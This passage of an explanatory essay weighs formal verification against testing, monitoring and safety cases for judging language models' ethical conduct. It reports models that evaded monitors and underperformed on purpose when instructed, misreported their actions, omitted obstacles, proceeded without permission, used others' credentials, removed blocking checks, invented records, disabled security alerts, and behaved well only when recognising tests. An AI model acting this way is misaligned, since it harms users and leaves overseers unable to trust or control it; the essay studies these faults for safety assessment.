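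*A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* explains why such a check is stronger than a low failure rate. It describes models trained to prove their answers to a verifier through an exchange of messages. The model succeeds only with high probability over a stated distribution of inputs, so it will sometimes fail to prove a correct answer. But the verifier is sound for every input, so no model can get it to accept a wrong answer. A failure therefore leaves the user without an answer, whereas a failure of the letter-writing model leaves the aunt worried.

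Avni and colleagues exclude free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs, and the correctness of the specification from their method. If a taxpayer understates her income, the proof is still valid, but for the false figure. For prose, no authority has published a decidable predicate for whether, for example, a letter is considerate.

### Payments, files and other exact actions

Language models increasingly act through tools, for instance by sending payments or changing files. This gives defenders of verified checkers a good reply to the labelling problem. A payment request has fixed fields for the amount and recipient, so a checker can apply a rule about the amount without a learned model to interpret the request. Drechsler and Plump also favour specifying tool calls and memory operations, because they think verifying the internals of arbitrary language models is unrealistic with current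 techniques.

For example, a checker can enforce a spending limit of £500 a day. It keeps a running total t, which starts at zero each morning. It allows a payment of p only if t + p is at most 500, and then adds p to t. The total starts below the limit and no permitted payment raises it above £500, so it never exceeds the limit. The proof holds for any model, as long as every payment goes through the checker and the bank carries out each request as written.

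Rules about the order of events work in the same way. Drechsler and Plump give the formula "always (dangerous_action -> authorized)", where a separate program sets "authorized" to true only after a person has given valid approval. Ramnauth and colleagues describe VeriGuard, a system that verifies a policy in advance and then checks each of an agent's actions against it. Such rules can prevent serious harm and, unlike the bounds on toxic answers, allow no failures within the model of the system.

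But the exact description covers only the call. A £200 payment could be rent, a gift or money for a fraudster, and the request might look the same in each case. A command to delete a photograph gives the file's name, but not whether it is the owner's only picture of her father. An email's recipient is exact, but its body is ordinary prose, so a rule against threatening emails again needs a labeller.

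Human approval has the same limit. If the model gives the user a false reason for a payment and she approves it, "authorized" is true and the payment satisfies the rule. To detect the deception, the checker would have to judge the model's explanation, which is in ordinary language.

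## Can tests and safety cases take the place of proof?

Nobody has proved that a language model will give honest reasons for a payment, but its developer can test how often it does. AI companies run many such tests before they release a model and publish the results in a system card, a document describing the model and its known risks. Some have also begun to use the results in longer arguments that a model is safe enough to deploy. Whether anyone should rely on learned ethics without verification depends largely on how well this evidence can substitute for proof.

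### What developers claim about their models' conduct

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) assesses the model's risk by comparing it with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had already judged that Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk", meaning roughly that it was very unlikely to do serious harm by acting against people's intentions. Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, and Anthropic found "no new concerning alignment properties" in it. If the verdict on Fable 5 is right, this is a good reason to expect little risk from Opus 5. But a mistake about Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5, and the comparison would miss any new faults that the tests can't detect.

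*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the card for an earlier Anthropic model, praises the card's candid account of its limits but argues that some of its verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify. Reading a model's written reasoning can't reveal reasoning the model didn't write down. Most of the evaluators were also models from the same family as the one they judged, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. These problems don't show that the model is unsafe.

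In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claimed that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its task in OpenAI's new tests. It was also significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in realistic browsing and office environments. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's internal use, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

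A halving is encouraging, but the number of flags depends on the monitor as well as the model. Suppose each model misbehaves in 100 tasks, and the monitor detects 80 of Sol's cases and 40 of Astra's. The flags would halve even though Astra behaves no better. This possibility matters because the same overview reports that Astra is harder to monitor. Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

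OpenAI points out that these results come largely from tests where it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. It also monitors the model's actions, so it can catch lapses that the written reasoning doesn't mention. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, so the case depends less on the company's own judgment.

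### Decisions that tests changed

Less than a month after releasing Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the new model did worse than Astra because it wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken and because it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when this might be unsafe (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards.

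These are ethical faults, and ordinary testing found them without a formal definition of honesty. Each false report was also as conclusive as a model checker's counterexample, since one lie refutes the claim that a model never lies. But the decision was probably easier than some. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it normal practice, since the model would not have been good for users. Safety and commercial interest therefore both favored the decision, and the case doesn't show what a company would do with a model that customers love but that fails the tests.

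Tests can also miss faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that a limited group inside the company used. The model failed in new ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. This was a good response, but it came after the failures, and they stayed inside the company only because it had cautiously limited access.

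OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra. This is reasonable, but it makes a later pass less informative, because each new candidate is another chance for a bad model to pass by luck. Suppose a bad candidate has a 10% chance of passing the tests. If a company trains five bad candidates independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, even though the tests are no worse than before.

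In November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for two new models. In passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI released them anyway, so a decline on one measure of honesty does not automatically block a release. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

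### What each kind of evidence can miss

In December 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can put a model in every possible situation. It instead combines several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of test tasks | Comparing models on known faults | Faults nobody has thought of, and changes in behaviour when a model recognises the test |
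| Monitoring of real work | Finding faults that arise in ordinary use | Rare failures, misconduct the monitor overlooks, and whatever the safeguards block first |
| Replays of real conversations with simulated tools | Comparing models on the same realistic tasks | Effects of differences between simulated and real tools |
| Audits by AI agents that look for misconduct | Finding rare or dangerous failures | How often those failures occur in ordinary use |

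Audits have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, and invented replacement records without telling the user. Monitoring of real work found an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent had interpreted the instruction as covering the alerts too. A list of test tasks would probably not include this misreading, but a verified rule against disabling alerts would have stopped it.

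### When a model can recognise a test

The statistical bounds on failure rates assume that a model meets the same mix of prompts in tests and in use. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies a case where testing itself breaks this assumption. The model's policy, π(a | h, z), is the probability of each action a given the conversation so far, h, and further information, z, which may include clues that a test is under way. These clues might be an artificial-looking file, an unusually neat dilemma or a simulated tool that responds oddly.

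Suppose model A never writes threatening letters, and model B writes them only in conversations that don't look like tests. If every test conversation looks like a test, A and B produce the same results. An evaluator who starts out thinking the model being tested is equally likely to be A or B should still think so after a billion clean trials, because each clean result was equally probable from either model.

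Santos-Grueiro calls two such models behaviourally equivalent under the test. Good conduct in the test therefore shows only that a model belongs to the group that would behave well there, which includes both A and B. This holds even if B has no plan to deceive and has only learned to be careful in conversations that resemble exam questions. Santos-Grueiro argues that to tell the two models apart, evaluators would need information beyond inputs and outputs, such as what happens inside the network.

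To show that a language model can behave like this, he fine-tuned a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, by ordinary supervised training. It complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled a test, but behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. The experiment, which used no harmful content, shows that ordinary training can produce a model of B's kind, but not that any commercial model is one.

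A and B are exactly tied only if B recognises every test. If B fails to recognise one test in a hundred and writes a threat each time, it would fail about 30 of 3,000 trials and have a negligible chance of passing them all. If it instead writes a threat in only 1% of the conversations it doesn't recognise as tests, it would fail one trial in 10,000 on average and have a 74% chance of passing all 3,000. Realistic tests are therefore good at exposing frequent misconduct but can miss rare misconduct.

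Recognising a test also doesn't always improve behaviour. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the tests still helped to rank them. This is only one finding about one kind of behaviour, but it suggests that developers can measure the gap between testing and use. They can do so only after release or in a close imitation of real use, which a more capable model may recognise as a test.

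### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is meant to connect such evidence to a decision. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for the most capable AI systems, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

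Suppose a company wants to release an assistant that pays bills and writes letters. Its safety case might contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It never pays out more than £500 a day | A proof about the checker, and tests that every payment goes through it |
| It writes threats in fewer than one letter in a thousand | 3,000 clean trials on requests drawn from real use, with a reliable judge |
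| It behaves as well in use as in the trials | A comparison between the trials and monitored use |
| Staff will stop it quickly if its conduct gets worse | Drills and a record of how staff handled earlier alarms |

The table shows that a safety case can include a proof. If each claim in the table has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. Santos-Grueiro's result threatens the claim about behaviour in use, and nobody has a well-founded way to estimate the chance that this claim is false.

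Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers usually begin by setting the system's boundary, which means listing the parts they are responsible for, and then describe the conditions in which it will operate. They usually concentrate on harm from intended use. Engineers can do this fairly precisely for an aircraft component. For a general chatbot, the operating conditions include almost anything a person might type, and people routinely try to trick it. Long argues that it isn't clear how to apply these methods to advanced AI, or whether they would work, because applying them immediately raises unsolved scientific problems.

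OpenAI has similar reservations. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities bring unexpected complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. It does call for structured safety documents before a company continues any reinforcement-learning run for a frontier model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment. The guidelines call for developers to track whether a model recognises tests, set thresholds at which that recognition blocks further work, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and use live monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

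According to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines would have several senior managers review each safety case. Any of them could veto the run, and those responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. thezvi welcomes the guidelines as far better than current practice but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on lists of risks, and wants attempted misconduct to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

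By November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases. It said that during research it restricts what models can reach because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". As models gain wider access, their own conduct and controls on the surrounding system become more important. OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's learned behaviour, which has the weakest guarantee, as more people come to depend on the model.

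### Reasons to require proof

People who want proof before deployment are partly concerned with accountability. When the smart home did not evacuate its occupants, its programmers could trace the failure to particular values and rules. If a language model writes the letter that frightens the aunt, her family can ask for an explanation, but the developer may have only test results to offer. Outsiders can also rerun a published proof, but they can rarely repeat a company's internal tests, so they have to trust whoever ran them.

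That trust has already suffered. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches and resigned because he thought AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. He argues that rules and laws will not be enough without a change in culture. His criticism is serious because a safety case depends on the judgment of the people who write it. But independent evaluators could address much of the problem without proofs, and a court can hold a company liable for harm even if nobody can find the faulty parameter.

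The argument matters in practice because of certification, which was one of Dennis and Fisher's reasons for verifying the uncrewed aircraft. Aviation regulators set a target of less than about one catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems per billion flight hours. As the earlier arithmetic shows, trials alone could not establish such a rate for a language model in any reasonable time.

Aviation certification doesn't generally require mathematical proof of software. Regulators accept reviews, extensive tests and a controlled development process, and treat formal proof as one possible source of evidence. This works because engineers can write down what each component should do and keep it within known conditions. Certification practice is therefore a better argument for demanding precise requirements and very strong evidence in dangerous settings than for demanding proof.

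Rare failures are the strongest reason for caution. A system that behaves well on average can still persuade someone to stop vital treatment. When a single failure is grave and irreversible, the usual practice of correcting faults found in use comes too late.

### Reasons to accept other evidence

Banning systems with unverified ethics would also have a drawback, because verified systems handle so few situations. People ask language models whether to report a colleague, how to refuse a relative money, or what to say to a dying friend. Nobody has written a verified program that can discuss these questions sensibly. If the alternative to a language model is a verified rule that doesn't fit the case, or no advice at all, verification does little to help the person asking.

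Some evidence suggests that people value this learned judgment. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) had Americans rate moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The study also found that participants preferred GPT models' moral justifications to those of a representative sample of Americans.

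This comes close to the persuasive justifications that Moor wanted as evidence of a machine's ethical competence. But preference training rewards answers that people rate highly, so we would expect high ratings whether or not the advice is good. The participants also judged written advice, not conduct. Such a study would miss faults like GPT-6.1 Astra's, because a model can write an admirable paragraph about honesty and still misreport what it did to a user's files.

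### Is the comparison with human professionals fair?

Nobody proves that a doctor or a pilot will act ethically. They pass exams, work under supervision and build up a record, and the public accepts this as enough even for life-and-death decisions. Santos-Grueiro's reasoning applies to people too, because they can behave differently when someone is watching. A learner may drive perfectly beside an examiner and then speed on the way home. If lack of proof were enough to rule out learned machine judgment, it would also rule out human judgment.

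Even so, an exam supports a stronger conclusion about a person than about a language model, because examiners have long experience of how human skill and character carry over from one situation to another. A doctor who can diagnose pneumonia and speak kindly to a patient is very unlikely to misread a request for quiet as an instruction to switch off the alarms. OpenAI still treats how well a language model's test results carry over to unfamiliar situations as a central research problem.

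Copies of a model also share their faults. Suppose each of 10,000 doctors independently has a 1% chance of holding some dangerous misconception. About 100 of them will have it, and a patient of one of those doctors who asks for a second opinion will probably get it from a doctor who doesn't. If 10,000 clinics instead use one model that has the same 1% chance, the expected number of affected clinics is still 100, but the actual number is either none or all 10,000, and asking another copy doesn't help.

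Having identical copies can also be an advantage, because a thousand trials of one copy are evidence about all of them, while an exam tests only one doctor. If developers find a fault, they can correct it in every copy at once, whereas a misconception among doctors may take years to disappear. This advantage is greatest for faults that tests can find. The faults that tests miss are the most dangerous, since every copy shares them.

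Responsibility is harder to transfer. Society can sue, disqualify or imprison a professional, and most professionals also care about doing right by the people they serve. These sanctions make no sense for a language model, so they have to fall on the people who develop and deploy it. OpenAI's proposal to hold managers to account for safety cases is a step in this direction, but it is internal to the company, whereas patients rely on a licensing body and courts that their doctor doesn't control.

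### How much assurance for which use?

Both sides can agree that the required assurance should rise with the possible harm. On the evidence-based view, the operator would start with how many failures are tolerable. Suppose a service answers ten million requests a year and the people affected would accept ten rude replies a year. The tolerable rate is then one in a million, and supporting it with 95% confidence would take about three million trials without a failure. If the failure is a death, and they would accept at most one in ten years, the rate falls to one in 100 million and the operator would need about 300 million trials without a failure, each judged correctly. At that point the operator has to narrow the use, add other safeguards or abandon it.

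People who require proof would limit the use of language models according to the kind of decision. The strictest version of this view would exclude the models from every ethically significant use. A more moderate version resembles Charisi and colleagues' hybrid, which uses fixed rules for the most serious decisions and learned preferences for the rest.

| Use | Moderate view that requires proof | View that accepts other evidence |
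|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters that the user reads before sending | Tests are enough | Tests, with a way to report bad drafts |
| Making payments | A verified limit on amounts | The same limit, since it costs little |
| Counselling people in distress | No open-ended conversation without a verified safeguard | A low rate of serious failures, human backup, and results at least as good as the help people would otherwise get |
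| Choosing where an aircraft makes an emergency landing | A verified decision-maker | A verified decision-maker, unless another has equally strong evidence |

The two views differ most over counselling, where the harm can be grave and nobody can formally specify a good answer. Someone who can't reach a counsellor may be better off with an unverified model than with nothing. To learn whether this is generally true, researchers would have to compare outcomes for people who use the model and similar people who don't. Even a study large enough to show ordinary benefits could be far too small to detect a rare fatal failure.
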